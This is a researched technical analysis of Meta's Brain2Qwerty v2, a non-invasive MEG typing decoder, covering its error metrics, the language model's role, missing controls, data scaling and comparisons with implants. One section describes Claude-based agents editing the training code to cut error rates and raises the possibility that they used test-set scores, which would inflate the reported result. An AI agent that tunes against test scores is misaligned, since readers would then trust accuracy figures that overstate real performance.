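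The output reads smoothly but is only a subordinate clause, which would be an odd thing for a language model to write if it had no evidence and fell back on a typical sentence. It also has the right number of words and nearly the right number of characters, and some of the letters match in order. "Allowed" and "fallen" share "all", and "this" and "the" share "th". The encoder's draft may have preserved these fragments, from which Qwen3 then built the wrong sentence. If so, the output was a bad guess based on poor evidence from the recording. One example can't settle this, since some of the matches could be coincidence.

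Qwen3 may instead have remembered the sentence, or part of it, from its fine-tuning. Madishetty checked for something similar in his own system, where a language model may write its own correction instead of choosing from a list of candidate sentences. He looked for cases where the model produced the correct sentence when it was not on the list, and found none. This is good evidence that his accuracy doesn't depend on memorised text. But he counted only correct sentences, so the check would miss an invented wrong one. To find out whether v2 recalls sentences, someone would have to search its training set for the wrong outputs as well.

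The n-gram model would probably have left visible errors in the sentence about cars, as it did in v1, where the text from the volunteer with the worst results included "numerad" for "numeros". The Decoder writes that the n-gram model rarely produces a real word. This can't be true in general, because a WER of 43% means that the model gets more than half of the words right. The claim is more plausible for participants with weak signals, whose drafts contain too few correct letters for local repairs.

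### Which errors matter more

The v2 team considers the word and semantic scores more relevant than the CER, because communication depends on meaning and not on matching every character. This is reasonable, since a sentence with three mangled words takes effort to decipher even if only three letters are wrong. At high error rates, some correct letters also lower the CER without helping a reader. In the stairs example, none of the typed sentence's meaning survived, although 45% of its characters seem to have been decoded correctly.

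Still, the measures the team prefers count the errors in a sentence without considering whether a reader can recognise them. Anyone who sees "cats are nit alloqed on thos riad" knows that something went wrong and can guess at the message or ask for it again. With "had she not fallen down the stairs", a reader may wonder about the change of subject, but the text itself contains no sign of an error.

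The person who produced the sentence is better able to catch errors because they know what they meant to write, provided that they can see the output and have some way to reject it. Someone who hears the decoded text through a speech synthesiser may act on an error before the user can object. The v2 experiment didn't test whether users can catch errors, since the volunteers typed without seeing any text.

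Small fluent errors may be more dangerous than large ones because they fit the conversation. Suppose v2 had dropped one word and produced "cars are allowed on this road". The WER would be only 1/7, or 14%, but the meaning would be reversed. A semantic score that compares sentence embeddings could also miss the error, because the two sentences have the same topic and nearly the same words. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), a different group, warn in *What Are We Actually Decoding?* that embedding-based scores reward similar meaning instead of exact recovery, which makes it harder to tell what a decoder has extracted from a weak signal.

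Qwen3 gets four more words in a hundred right than the n-gram model, but its mistakes are harder to notice, so the choice between them is closer than it looks from WER alone. A communication aid could reduce the problem by comparing Qwen3's sentence with the encoder's draft and marking words that share few letters with the draft. This would probably mark most of the sentence in the stairs example. It would also mark some good corrections, and it would miss "nine" instead of "mine", where the draft and the output differ by one letter.

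### How much of a sentence comes from the brain?

If Qwen3 turns "bresd" into "bread", the brain signal supplied four letters and the language model supplied the other, so it makes little sense to credit the word to just one of them. It is more useful to ask whether v2 would have come as close to the typed sentence with a different recording, or with none at all.

Jayalath and Parker Jones tested this on their decoder SimpleB2T, which processes each word of heard speech separately to avoid the timing shortcut. They assembled 100 short hospital requests from MEG responses to individual words, using a 92-word vocabulary and five responses per word. They gave the decoder each word's start time and the number of words in the sentence, and the language model Qwen3-8B helped select the most plausible sentence.

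| Input | WER |
|---|---|
| Language model with no brain data | 73.8% |
| Language model with noise | 97.1% |
| Language model with shuffled brain data | 88.3% |
| Brain data with no language model | 74.3% |
| Language model with matched brain data | 36.6% |

The language model alone got about a quarter of the words right. It had the list of 92 words, the length of each sentence, and a prompt that began "A patient communicates a short request to hospital staff." It always produced the same sentence for a given length, but some of the words matched because short requests to hospital staff resemble one another. This baseline depends heavily on the test sentences, so a decoder can look good simply because they are easy to guess. On another 100 sentences, with a wider range of topics, the language model alone had a WER of 91.8%.

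For the noise control, the two researchers replaced each stretch of MEG with random numbers that had the same average and variance as real MEG at every sensor and time point, estimated from 10,000 training examples. The neural network processed the noise as usual, and the program combined the results with the language model. The WER rose to 97.1%, because the meaningless scores for each word pulled the language model away from sentences it would otherwise have chosen. If the system had relied only on the language model, the WER would have stayed near 73.8%.

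Noise is an imperfect control because it lacks the patterns of real MEG over space and time, so a decoder might fail on it merely because it has never encountered such input. Jayalath and Parker Jones therefore also took the network's embeddings of real recordings and randomly assigned them to the wrong words, which kept the embeddings realistic but broke their match with the sentence. The WER was 88.3%, compared with 36.6% for the correct match. This is strong evidence that the output depended on what the person had heard at that moment.

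The brain data alone and the language model alone each had a word error rate (WER) of about 74%, but combining them lowered it to 36.6%. The brain data helped most with verbs, and the language model helped a lot with function words such as "the" and "to". Their errors differed, so each could correct some of the other's.

### When the language model has too much influence

SimpleB2T has a setting for the language model's weight. The word error rate was 74.3% at a weight of 0, fell to 36.6% at 0.5, and rose to 59.7% at 2. When the weight was too high, the language model replaced correct words with more likely ones.

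The best weight for the language model depends on signal quality. With one brain response per word, Jayalath and Parker Jones chose a weight of 1.5, and with three or more they chose 0.5. *Integrating Language Models into Listened and Imagined Speech Decoding from MEG* reports the same pattern for people who imagined words instead of hearing them. Imagined speech gives weaker evidence, and the best balance shifted towards the language model.

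Relying more on the language model when the signal is poor is sensible, and it lowers the average error. But it also means that people with the weakest signals get the sentences with the most guesswork, and they may be the people who most need to know when the output is a guess.

v2 has no such weight to adjust, and all nine participants share one averaged adapter. Qwen3 can still respond to the quality of a draft, because a string full of impossible letter combinations is a sign of a poor recording. But it may not strike the right balance for the weakest participants, and it could lower the average WER while raising the WER of some individuals. Comparing Qwen3 with the encoder and the n-gram model for each person would help to show whether this happens.

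The prompt also affects accuracy. When Jayalath and Parker Jones replaced the hospital prompt with a generic one, SimpleB2T's WER rose from 36.6% to 55.2% on the same brain data. The hospital prompt had helped by indicating what kind of message to expect. A real communication aid could legitimately use such information, for example that the user is in hospital, but an experiment that provides it needs a language-model-only baseline with the same prompt.

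### Did v2 pass such tests?

The Decoder, *Text Without Typing* and Madishetty describe several comparisons for v2, but none mentions a test that used the language model alone, replaced the recordings with noise or shuffled them. The published comparisons remove parts of the system, which tests something somewhat different.

The encoder gets at least 45% of the words right before Qwen3 receives any input, so the language model can't be writing everything. Guessing common letters can't explain this accuracy, but the encoder may have learned some English spelling from the training sentences, so the figure doesn't measure the brain signal's contribution exactly. Still, this result makes v2 easier to trust than a system that produces no text until its language model writes the final sentence.

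Madishetty reports that the v2 team similarly concluded that the encoder's quality matters most for the final result and that improving it should come first.

The 16-percentage-point drop in WER from the encoder to the full system is harder to interpret, because it is the difference between the words that the later stages correct and the words that they spoil. WER would fall by 16 points if Qwen3 corrected 20 words in a hundred and spoiled four, or if it corrected 30 and spoiled 14. The second system would be much less trustworthy, because many of its errors would replace words that the encoder had decoded correctly. Counting corrected and spoiled words separately would need only the encoder's drafts, Qwen3's sentences and the correct text.

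For v2, a language-model-only test would probably be too easy to pass. Its sentences are more varied than requests to hospital staff, and Qwen3 isn't limited to 92 words, so without any input it would get very few words right. Three other tests would be more informative:

- Duration-matched noise would show how many words the whole system gets right without any brain signal.
- Scoring each decoded sentence against the text of a different trial would show how many words match by chance.
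- Giving Qwen3 the correct draft with another sentence's word embeddings would test whether the embeddings contain information about the particular words. If the WER stayed at 39%, they would not.

Shuffling the embeddings would also test the aligner more fairly than giving Qwen3 only the characters, because Qwen3 would still receive both types of input and only the match between them would be wrong.

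Zhang, Liu and colleagues would avoid generated text altogether when testing whether a decoder uses information from the brain. They argue that a finished sentence combines neural evidence with the language model's predictions, so fluency and high semantic scores don't show where the information came from. In their experiments on heard speech, a decoder had to pick the right three-second stretch of audio from a fixed set of candidates. This test has a known chance level and uses no language model to fill gaps. On their main dataset, the decoder ranked the right stretch first among 1,464 candidates 44% of the time.

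The v2 encoder would suit a similar test. Its CTC output can give a probability for any text, so a program could score each sentence in the test set against a recording and check how often the typed sentence ranks first. For the recording behind the stairs example, this would show whether the encoder's output contained any usable evidence for "cars are not allowed on this road" that Qwen3 then lost.

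Researchers outside the project can't easily run these tests, because the v2 recordings don't appear to be public. At launch, Meta released the training code for both versions, but the Basque Center on Cognition, Brain and Language released only the v1 data. According to gmagazine, the v2 data is under embargo until a journal accepts the paper, and there is no sign of a release since then. InfoQ writes that the training data is available on Hugging Face, but the dataset there, *DECOMEG*, contains only the v1 recordings.

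Anyone can use v2's code to train a model on those older recordings, but they contain only 128 different sentences and, for most volunteers, about an hour of data, so a poor result would be weak evidence about v2 itself. For now, only people with access to the newer recordings can run the noise and shuffling tests, or check whether anyone in the training set typed a sentence about falling down the stairs.

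## What changed between the versions and what each change contributed

Between the two versions of Brain2Qwerty, the researchers changed the decoder, the recordings and the task itself:

| | v1 | v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Input | MEG or EEG, in half-second windows around each key press | MEG only, one continuous stretch per sentence |
| Timing information | Time of every key press | None |
| Encoder | Convolutional network and transformer | Convolutional network and conformer |
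| Word stage | None | Aligner |
| Language model | 9-gram character model | Fine-tuned Qwen3-4B |
| Participants | 35 (20 with MEG, 20 with EEG, five of them with both) | 9 |
| Recording per person | About 1 hour for most | 10 hours |
| Typed sentences | About 5,100 with MEG and 4,000 with EEG, from only 128 different sentences | About 22,000, far more varied |
| Presentation of the sentences | Words on a screen | Speech |
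| Language | Spanish | English |

v2 changed so many things at once that comparing the two published scores doesn't show what any one change contributed. The character error rates, 29% for v1 with MEG and 31% for v2, aren't directly comparable because v1 received the number of characters from the keyboard log. Nearly all its errors were therefore wrong letters, while v2 can also miss characters or add extra ones, so its higher rate doesn't mean that nothing improved.

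Brain2Qwerty v2 used 90 hours of recordings and 22,000 sentences, each a little over four times the total for v1's MEG data. The v1 MEG volunteers typed 193,000 characters at 152 a minute, which comes to about 21 hours of recording. Reports often mention ten times more data, which is about right per person.

### Which version the published figures describe

Some reports attribute v1's components to v2. gmagazine lists a convolutional encoder, a transformer and a character-level language model, then adds fine-tuned LLMs, a combination found in neither version. It cites Meta's code repository, where the two versions are in neighbouring folders, so the writer may have used the wrong folder. i-SCOOP's *Brain2Qwerty v2 turns brain activity into typed sentences* describes v2 as using v1's half-second windows and 9-gram model. It first reports that v2 no longer needs the key-press times, but later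 lists this need as a remaining obstacle.

A more serious mix-up concerns the source of the 43% word error rate (WER). *Text Without Typing* gives 43% as v1's result and 39% as v2's, which makes the whole upgrade seem to have cut the error rate by four percentage points. According to The Decoder, the 43% comes from v1's method of correcting an encoder's output with an n-gram model. Madishetty describes it as the result of adding an n-gram model to v2's own encoder, which has a WER of 55% by itself.

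Their account is almost certainly right. Madishetty notes that the v1 paper reports only character error rates, so it contains no WER of 43%. Other reports also imply a much higher figure for v1. InfoQ writes that v2's WER is nearly twice as good as v1's, which would put v1's below 78%. The Next Web writes that v1 "topped out around 48 per cent". If this means word accuracy, even v1's best result was a WER of 52%, so its average can't have been 43%. Both articles contain other mistakes about the two versions, so they are only supporting evidence.

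Both cases used the same encoder and recordings, so the four-point difference measures only the effect of replacing the n-gram model with the aligner and Qwen3. It doesn't include the contributions of the new encoder or the additional data.

### How accuracy improves with more recordings

*Text Without Typing* reports that the v2 encoder's character error rate (CER) was roughly 50% when trained on 20 hours of recordings and roughly 25% when trained on 90 hours. The rate was still falling when the team had used all its data.

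Zhang and colleagues describe the improvement as log-linear. This means that multiplying the amount of data by a given factor always lowers the error rate by the same number of percentage points. Going from 20 to 40 hours helps as much as going from 40 to 80. As a formula:

CER(h) = CER(h<sub>0</sub>) − b × log<sub>2</sub>(h / h<sub>0</sub>)

Here h is the number of hours, h<sub>0</sub> is the starting amount, and b is the points gained with each doubling. Going from 20 to 90 hours is a 4.5-fold increase, or 2.17 doublings, so b = 25 / 2.17 ≈ 11.5.

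Each additional hour of recording lowers the CER by less than the one before. Adding 20 hours would lower it by 11.5 points when starting from 20 hours, but by only about 3.3 points when starting from 90.

These numbers are approximate. The Decoder reports a final encoder CER of 28%, not 25%, which would reduce the slope to about 10 points per doubling.

The line can't continue for long. If another 4.5-fold increase lowered the CER by another 25 points, the encoder would make no errors at all with 405 hours of data, and beyond that its error rate would be negative. The improvement has to slow down somewhere before this point, and two rounded values can't show where. Many other curves pass through them, for example:

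| Training data | Log-linear | Error halves with each 4.5-fold increase | Error levels off at 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 90 hours | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 180 hours | 13.5% | 18% | 21% |
| 405 hours | 0% | 12.5% | 18% |

The curves match on the existing data but differ by 18 points at 405 hours. Recording that much would take 45 hours from each of the nine volunteers, or 10 hours each from about 40 people. Even 90 more hours would help to tell the curves apart.

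There is good reason to expect a lower limit on errors, because more training data helps the network learn which signals go with which letters but doesn't add information to the signal. If two neighbouring fingers sometimes produce fields that the sensors can't distinguish, the network will still confuse those letters however much training data it gets. The lack of a plateau shows only that the encoder had not reached such a limit at 90 hours. i-SCOOP goes further, concluding that data collection is holding the technology back rather than fundamental limits of the signal.

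Meta suggests that more data alone could further narrow the gap with surgical implants, though the paper's abstract suggests only that data could "partially" bridge it.

The CER might also understate the benefit of more data. Madishetty points out that a word is right only if all its sounds are right, so improvements probably matter more when the error rate is already low. The same applies to letters. If errors were independent, lowering the CER from 50% to 40% would raise the share of correct five-letter words from 3% to 8%, while lowering it from 20% to 10% would raise the share from 33% to 59%. Errors in v2 aren't independent, so the real effect would be smaller, but word accuracy could keep rising quickly for a while after the CER curve begins to flatten.

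Earlier studies also found that more data helps. For v1, i-SCOOP reports a correlation of −0.93 between the amount of training data and the CER, which shows that the relationship was consistent but not how steep it was. *Towards decoding individual words from non invasive brain recordings*, which drew on 723 participants, found that decoding improved with more training data. That result is harder to interpret because Jayalath and Parker Jones discovered a timing shortcut in the method. Some of the additional data may have taught the network to make better use of word durations instead of brain activity.

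### Training on nine people together

Training on all nine volunteers' recordings together, 90 hours in total, lowered the median participant's word error rate (WER) from 66.5% to 47.8% without any additional recording. Heads and brains differ, so it wasn't certain that the system could learn from everyone's recordings at once.

*Text Without Typing*, which gives these figures, doesn't specify which stages of the system the comparison includes. The published averages for three configurations give some indication, because a median of 47.8% across nine people limits what the average can be:

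| Configuration | Average WER | What a median of 47.8% would require |
|---|---|---|
| Full v2 | 39% | The four best participants average 28% or less |
| Encoder with n-gram model | 43% | The four best participants average 37% or less |
| Encoder alone | 55% | The four worst participants average 64% or more |

The full system is the least likely source of the 47.8%, since its four best participants would have to be far ahead of the other five. The encoder alone is more plausible, because a few people with weak signals would pull the average above the median. The figure could also come from the n-gram configuration or from a separate experiment with different settings. It shouldn't be read as the full system's typical result.

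Combined training probably works because typists use the same keyboard, and the parts of the motor cortex that control the fingers lie in roughly the same place in everyone. A network can learn from all nine people what a key press generally looks like, then adjust for individual differences, as v1 did with its subject-specific layer.

Combined training may have failed with the implant decoder BIT because an implant records from a small group of cells that differs from patient to patient. MEG combines the activity of many thousands of cells, which loses detail but may make signals from different people more alike. MEG decoders also have more to gain from extra examples because MEG signals are noisier.

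It is still unclear how much other people's recordings help decode a person's sentences, compared with more of that person's own. The scaling curve would help answer this if we knew whose recordings made up its 20-hour point. The curve shows the benefit of adding people if those 20 hours were the complete recordings of two people, but the benefit of recording the same people for longer if they were a little over two hours from each of the nine. A laboratory planning its next study would need to know which, since recruiting 40 volunteers is very different from keeping nine in the scanner for 45 hours each.

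A direct test would compare a system trained on ten hours of one person's typing with a system trained on five of those hours and five from someone else. If both decoded the first person's sentences equally well, the other person's data would be as useful for training as the first person's own.

The comparison also doesn't show how well v2 would work for a new user, because the combined training included ten hours from every person it was tested on. To find out, the team could train on eight participants and test on the ninth, with and without brief calibration.

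### Did the data or the design make the difference?

In a post quoted by InfoQ, Tory Green, co-founder of the computing company io.net, attributes the improvement from v1 to v2 almost entirely to the tenfold increase in training data, not to an architectural breakthrough. Green considers this good news because a shortage of recordings is easier to fix than a fundamental problem.

The scaling results support much of this. The encoder's CER fell by half between 20 and 90 hours of data, with no reported change in architecture. A rough comparison with v1 supports the same conclusion. v1's networks learned from at most 21 hours of MEG and, without the n-gram model, had a CER of 38% on correctly typed characters. With about the same amount of data, v2's encoder had a CER of roughly 50%, so it doesn't appear to be more accurate than v1's networks when data is limited.

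This comparison favors v1, though. v1 was given the key-press times, which made its task much easier. Its volunteers also typed the same 128 sentences repeatedly, so its training and test sentences probably shared more words.

Green's account also omits the new design's main achievement, which was decoding sentences without key-press times. With 90 hours of recordings, v1 would probably have made far fewer errors, but it would still have needed those times from the keyboard log. The new encoder needed the larger dataset to work without them. Because the two changes depended on each other, there may be no meaningful way to give each a percentage of the credit.

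Architecture can also make a large difference to accuracy, as Madishetty's switch to a conformer shows. He trained his encoders on the same 8,500 sentences of muscle recordings and measured each change to his system separately. In total, he lowered WER by 32.6 points from the published result for those recordings. Better decoding settings contributed 10.5 points, the new encoder 14.5, and the later stages, including a fine-tuned language model, 7.6. There is no such breakdown for the step from v1 to v2.

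The v2 recordings would make one possible, because the keyboard logged the key presses even though v2 doesn't use them. The team could train three systems on two amounts of data and test them all on the same sentences, without a language model:

| | 1 hour per person | 10 hours per person |
|---|---|---|
| v1 networks, with key-press times | A | B |
| v2 encoder, with key-press times | C | D |
| v2 encoder, without key-press times | E | F |

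For the middle row, the program would take the conformer's embeddings at the moment of each key press and classify them, as v1 does. Comparing A with B would show how much the old design improves with more data. Comparing B with D would show how much the new architecture helps, and comparing D with F would show how much performance drops without the key-press times. If Green is right, B should be far better than A and almost as good as D. If the conformer needs a lot of data before it helps, D should beat B by more than C beats A.

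Even B alone would give v1's score on the new recordings. Readers of *Text Without Typing* might think the 43% is that score.

Until someone runs this experiment, the most reasonable reading is that most of the encoder's accuracy comes from the additional data and that the new architecture allows the encoder to work from a continuous signal. The last stages added a smaller gain in word accuracy, measured on the same recordings.

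### What the AI agents found

Zhang and colleagues also attribute part of v2's accuracy to AI agents that improved the decoder by rewriting its code. An agent here is a language model that can, by itself, edit a program, start a training run and use the resulting error rate to choose what to try next.

The team used three independent agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to The Decoder, the agents' task was to lower the error rate, and they found several techniques that worked for all nine participants, including label smoothing, modality dropout and shorter prompts. The last two affect what Qwen3 receives as input, so the agents probably did much of their work on the language-model stage.

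**Label smoothing** makes a network less certain of its answers. In ordinary training, the target is a probability of 1 for the correct answer and 0 for everything else. The network can always lower its loss a little by becoming more confident, even when it is already right. Label smoothing takes a small share ε of the target probability and spreads it evenly over all K possible answers:

target for the correct answer = 1 − ε + ε / K

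target for each other answer = ε / K

Suppose that the correct word is "bread", that there are only three other candidates, and that ε is 0.1. The target for "bread" is then 0.925, and the target for each of the others is 0.025. The loss for three different predictions would be:

| Probability of "bread" | Probability of each other word | Ordinary loss | Loss with label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
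| 0.700 | 0.100 | 0.357 | 0.503 |
| 0.925 | 0.025 | 0.078 | 0.349 |
| 0.997 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.521 |

Ordinary training rewards the most extreme prediction. Label smoothing rewards predictions that match the softened targets, so it penalises near-certainty more than moderate doubt. This makes sense for MEG because some training sentences have a very poor signal, and a network trained to be certain about them can only do so by memorising them.

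**Modality dropout**, which randomly withholds one kind of input during training, can prepare Qwen3 for missing embeddings and also train it to use the embeddings when they are present. Qwen3 can already process text, so the encoder's characters are easier for it to use, and it might learn to rely on them and largely ignore the embeddings. If training sometimes removes the characters, Qwen3 has to work from the embeddings alone, which should also help it in normal use when the characters are poor.

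**Shorter prompts** give Qwen3 fewer words of instruction. Before fine-tuning, the model needs an explanation of the task, such as what kind of text it will receive and which errors to expect. After fine-tuning on thousands of examples, the adapter has learned this, and a long explanation only adds the same words to every prompt. Removing them leaves fewer irrelevant tokens for the attention layers to process and slightly reduces the compute needed for each training run.

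Machine-learning researchers already knew all three techniques. The agents picked them out of many possibilities, wrote the code and checked that they helped, which is useful work that takes up much of an engineer's time. The improvements held for all nine participants, which would be unlikely if the changes had helped only by chance.

The Decoder reports that the agents beat a standard optimisation method by a clear margin, but doesn't name the method. Standard methods usually search through settings that a person has chosen in advance, such as the learning rate or the size of a layer. They can't introduce modality dropout unless someone has already programmed it as an option. The agents could change the code, so they may have done better because they had more options, not because they searched more cleverly. Giving the standard method the same three techniques as settings would show whether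 this is the reason. Both would need the same amount of computing and several runs, because error rates can vary slightly between training runs with identical settings.

None of the accounts gives how many points the agents took off v2's error rate, so it is hard to judge whether they belong beside deep learning and the fine-tuned language model in the abstract's list of the three main ways AI made the result possible. Meta's announcement describes a more modest role, in which the agents explored possible improvements and engineers chose the final training settings by hand.

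When agents or people try hundreds of changes and keep those that score best, they will keep some that were merely lucky on the sentences used for scoring. Madishetty avoided this by choosing all his settings on one group of 760 sentences and using the 400 test sentences only once, at the end. The published 39% for v2 is somewhat too optimistic if the agents had access to the scores on the test sentences, and unaffected if they never did.

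The agents did much worse when the researchers gave them an open-ended task. They made extensive changes to the code, and most of the resulting computing jobs crashed. This is probably because they got less useful feedback. A small change to a working program almost always produces a new error rate, which shows whether the change helped. When an agent rewrites several parts at once, a single mismatch between them can stop the whole run before it shows whether the idea was good.

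Based on its work with Claude Opus 4.6, the team concluded that human research remains essential for now. Anthropic has since released stronger models, and repeating the open-ended task with a current one would be fairly easy because it needs no new recordings.

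## How far the system is from implants and from patients

When Meta announced v2, it compared the system's 61% word accuracy with 8% for other non-invasive methods, which exaggerates v2's lead. Meta also described v2 as approaching levels of accuracy that used to require brain surgery, which makes the gap between v2 and implants look smaller than it is.

### Where the 8% comes from

Meta gives no source for the 8%, but it fits the 2023 fMRI study by Tang and colleagues. Andy Matuschak's notes on *Semantic reconstruction of continuous language from non-invasive brain recordings* give that study's WER as 92% to 94%, or a word accuracy of at most 8%. The Decoder reports the same range for an fMRI study it doesn't name.

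Tang's decoder was instead meant to recover the gist of speech that people heard. It mostly can't recover the exact wording because, as *Towards decoding individual words from non invasive brain recordings* explains, each fMRI image reflects several seconds of words. Suppose someone hears "we ran out of milk this morning" and the decoder produces "there was nothing left to drink at breakfast". The output keeps much of the meaning, but no word matches, so the WER is 8/7, or 114%. Matuschak therefore calls the ordinary WER misleading for this study.

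The jump from 8% to 61% therefore reflects a better decoder, a much faster scanner, a task that involves moving the fingers, and a score that suits only one of the two systems.

The 8% also leaves out a lot of non-invasive work. Jayalath and Parker Jones's SimpleB2T reached 63% word accuracy, slightly higher than v2, but on a far easier test with only 92 possible words.

Spellers are missing too, although people can already communicate with them. They don't decode language. In a typical speller, the letters on a screen flicker in different patterns, and the program works out from the brain's visual response which letter the person is looking at. This is slow. *Optimising non-invasive brain-computer interface systems for free communication between naïve human participants* (Renton, Mattingley and Painter, 2019) puts the best reported speed at about 10 words a minute, mostly for experienced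 users typing the same phrases repeatedly.

### Compared with implants

The Decoder gives a WER below 2% for typing with an implant, which matches the result of Jude and colleagues. Speech implants are about as accurate. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a man with ALS who used a speech implant at home for nearly two years.

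| | Brain2Qwerty v2 | Typing implant (Jude and colleagues) | Speech implant (Card and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 9 healthy volunteers | 2 people with paralysis | 1 man with ALS |
| Task | Typing sentences they had heard | Attempting to type | Attempting to say sentences shown on a screen |
| Vocabulary | No fixed list | Full keyboard | 125,000 words |
| WER | 39% on average, 22% for the best volunteer | 1.6% for the faster participant | Under 1% with voice, 3.5% silently |

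A ten-word sentence from v2 contains about four word errors on average. The typing implant, with a word error rate of 1.6%, makes about one error in every six such sentences. That rate comes from one of the implant's two users, who typed up to 110 characters a minute. The other reached 47, according to Nature Asia. It is therefore fairer to compare the 1.6% with the error rate of v2's best volunteer, which at 22% is still about 14 times as high.

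Much of this gap exists before any language model is applied. *Learning-related population dynamics in right and left dorsal premotor cortex* (Hashimoto, Jude and colleagues, 2026) analyses seven sessions with the faster typist. The neural network's raw output had an average character error rate of 10.2%, compared with 28% for v2's encoder. With so few wrong letters, a 5-gram model is apparently enough to get nearly every word right. A stronger language model than Qwen3 is unlikely to bring v2 to that accuracy, because the encoder's drafts have lost too much information.

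Meta's claim has some basis if "approaching" refers to older implant systems. The 2024 implant decoder by Feng and colleagues had a WER of 24.69%, slightly higher than the WER for v2's best volunteer. But BIT has since reached 5.10% in the same contest. Zhang and colleagues are more careful in the paper's abstract than Meta is in its post, and write that non-invasive methods are "still lagging behind".

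Error rates from different studies are also hard to compare because they depend on which words a system can produce. A decoder with 50 words may never make a mistake and still be unable to express most of what its user wants to say. Jayalath, Ballyk and Parker Jones (2026), in *A Common Measure of Communication for Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces*, propose a score that takes this into account:

score = C × I

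C is the probability that the system's vocabulary contains the word a person wants. I is the information, in bits, that the output gives about that word when the vocabulary contains it. Suppose a person chooses among 1,000 equally likely words. A perfect decoder for 50 of them has C = 0.05 and I = log<sub>2</sub> 50 = 5.64, so its score is C × I = 0.28 bits. A decoder that covers all 1,000 words but gets only half of them right scores 3.98 bits.

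Measured against everyday spoken English, a 2024 version of the speech implant conveys 93.7% of the available information. Tang's fMRI system conveys 3.6%, and the best of three MEG results is 2.4%. The non-invasive systems in this comparison all decode language that people hear or see, so v2 isn't among them.

A rough estimate for v2 assumes that it can write any word, gets 61% of words right and spreads its errors evenly over the vocabulary. A reader who could spot every wrong word would then receive 61% of the information. Real readers can't, so the score would be a little lower, and lower still if rare words go wrong more often, as they did in v1. On this estimate, v2 is far behind the implant and far ahead of the earlier non-invasive systems, though it has the advantage over them of decoding finger movements instead of heard speech.

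All of v2's results come from volunteers copying given sentences in a laboratory, where 28% of the best volunteer's sentences were decoded perfectly. Everyday use is harder. Card and colleagues measured over 99% word accuracy when the man copied sentences aloud. At that rate, about 90% of ten-word sentences would be perfect if errors were independent. But he rated only 53.3% of the 183,060 sentences he produced in daily life as completely correct. The drop has several causes, since some of these sentences were very long, he often spoke silently, and older versions of the decoder produced many of them. Still, v2 would probably lose accuracy too if people typed whatever they wanted.

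A non-invasive system could still help the many people who can't have brain surgery or don't want it. For them, the alternatives are spellers and eye trackers. ScienceBlog's *The Brain That Learned to Type Again* describes eye trackers as so laborious, at a few words a minute, that some people give them up. A decoder working at typing speed would be a big improvement if its text were reliable enough, but at 39% the text isn't reliable enough.

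### Actual, attempted and imagined typing

v2's volunteers could move their fingers, and the people it is meant for often can't. What happens in the brain and body depends on the kind of typing:

- **Actual typing:** the motor cortex sends commands, the fingers move, and sensations of touch and position return to the brain.
- **Attempted typing:** a person with paralysis tries to press the keys. The brain produces commands, but the fingers stay still and send back little or no sensation of movement.
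- **Imagined typing:** the person pictures the movement without trying to make it.

The v2 study covered only actual typing. Its encoder may partly depend on sensory feedback from the hands, which a paralysed person would lack. In v1, the two hands were easiest to tell apart 40 milliseconds after the key press. Touch signals from the hand take only about 20 milliseconds to reach the cortex, so they could have contributed. These results don't show how much accuracy would be lost without that feedback.

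The best evidence for attempted typing comes from the two implant users. One has ALS and controls little more than his eye muscles, and the other has a complete spinal cord injury in the neck. Hashimoto and colleagues asked the second man to attempt 30 finger movements, three for each finger. A neural network distinguished among these movements and rest with 94.2% accuracy, even though his fingers didn't move. With practice, his typing speed rose from 30–40 characters a minute to 110, while the decoder's accuracy stayed about the same.

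A patient might therefore learn to produce these commands faster, but this evidence comes from implants. The closest MEG evidence concerns speech. In *Neural Decoding of Spontaneous Overt and Intended Speech* (Dash, Ferrari and Wang, 2024), seven healthy people said "yes" or "no" whenever they liked. A network identified the word with 90.4% accuracy from overt speech but only 67.2% from intended speech, where guessing would give 50%. These people went on to speak, so the result doesn't directly apply to someone who can't, but it suggests that much of the usable MEG signal comes with the movement.

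Even with implants, accuracy depends on how a person tries to speak. In Card and colleagues' study, decoding was less accurate when the man mouthed words silently than when he used his voice, perhaps because the two produce different neural activity. He also mouthed words faster than he voiced them, which may explain some of the difference.

Lévy and colleagues wrote that v1 might suit patients who can still move somewhat, but not people who are completely locked in. They suggested trying imagined typing, or developing a decoder that works on people it wasn't trained on.

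v2 does remove one obstacle. Without the need for key-press times, a patient could provide training data without a working keyboard. Jude and colleagues calibrated their implant in a similar way, by showing a sentence and having the participant attempt to type it. Researchers could do the same in an MEG scanner. They could also start with healthy volunteers who imagine typing, and test whether a decoder trained on their real typing still works.

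ScienceBlog notes that the typing implant can't help anyone whose motor cortex no longer produces activity related to finger movements, and the same would apply to v2.

### Getting out of the shielded room

A conventional MEG scanner is impractical at home because it needs liquid helium and a shielded room, and the user has to keep their head still in a rigid helmet. EEG is portable but far less accurate.

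The v2 team proposes optically pumped magnetometers (OPMs) as a solution. An OPM is a small sensor that shines a laser through a vapour of metal atoms and measures how much light gets through, which changes with the magnetic field. OPMs need no liquid helium, so they can sit almost directly on the scalp, where the brain's field is stronger, and they can move with the head.

According to The Decoder, v2 performed nearly as well when the team used only half the sensors. This is plausible because neighbouring sensors pick up much of the same activity, and typing mainly involves one region of the brain. A wearable device might work with fewer sensors, which would make it lighter and cheaper.

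But the signals still came from superconducting sensors in a shielded room, so the test doesn't show how well v2 would handle the noise of OPMs or a moving head. The difficulty of the test also depends on which half the team removed, which The Decoder doesn't specify. The scanner used for v1 has three channels at each of 102 positions. If v2 used the same type and the team removed half the channels at random, about seven in eight positions would keep at least one channel. That would be a much easier test than leaving half the head uncovered.

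OPMs have worked in simpler interfaces. *Practical real-time MEG-based neural interfacing with optically pumped magnetometers* describes a live speller in which people chose from eight flickering characters and a backspace. *Low count of optically pumped magnetometers furnishes a reliable real-time access* (2024) reports that, under optimal recording conditions, OPM signals are good enough for interfaces controlled by imagined movement. Both tasks are much easier than distinguishing 26 letters typed with overlapping finger movements.

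Even the smaller OPM systems, which use room-temperature sensors, need a shielded environment, so Road to VR's *Meta's Brain AI Takes a Step Closer to Telepathy* describes magnetic interference as the main barrier to consumer devices. *Neuromagnetism "On the Cheap"* (2026) evaluates a cheaper setup for recording brain responses related to movement and touch. It uses a cylindrical shield instead of a shielded room and places sensors over only part of the head. This setup could suit typing, but it isn't portable because the person has to be inside the shield.

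### Why v2 doesn't read thoughts

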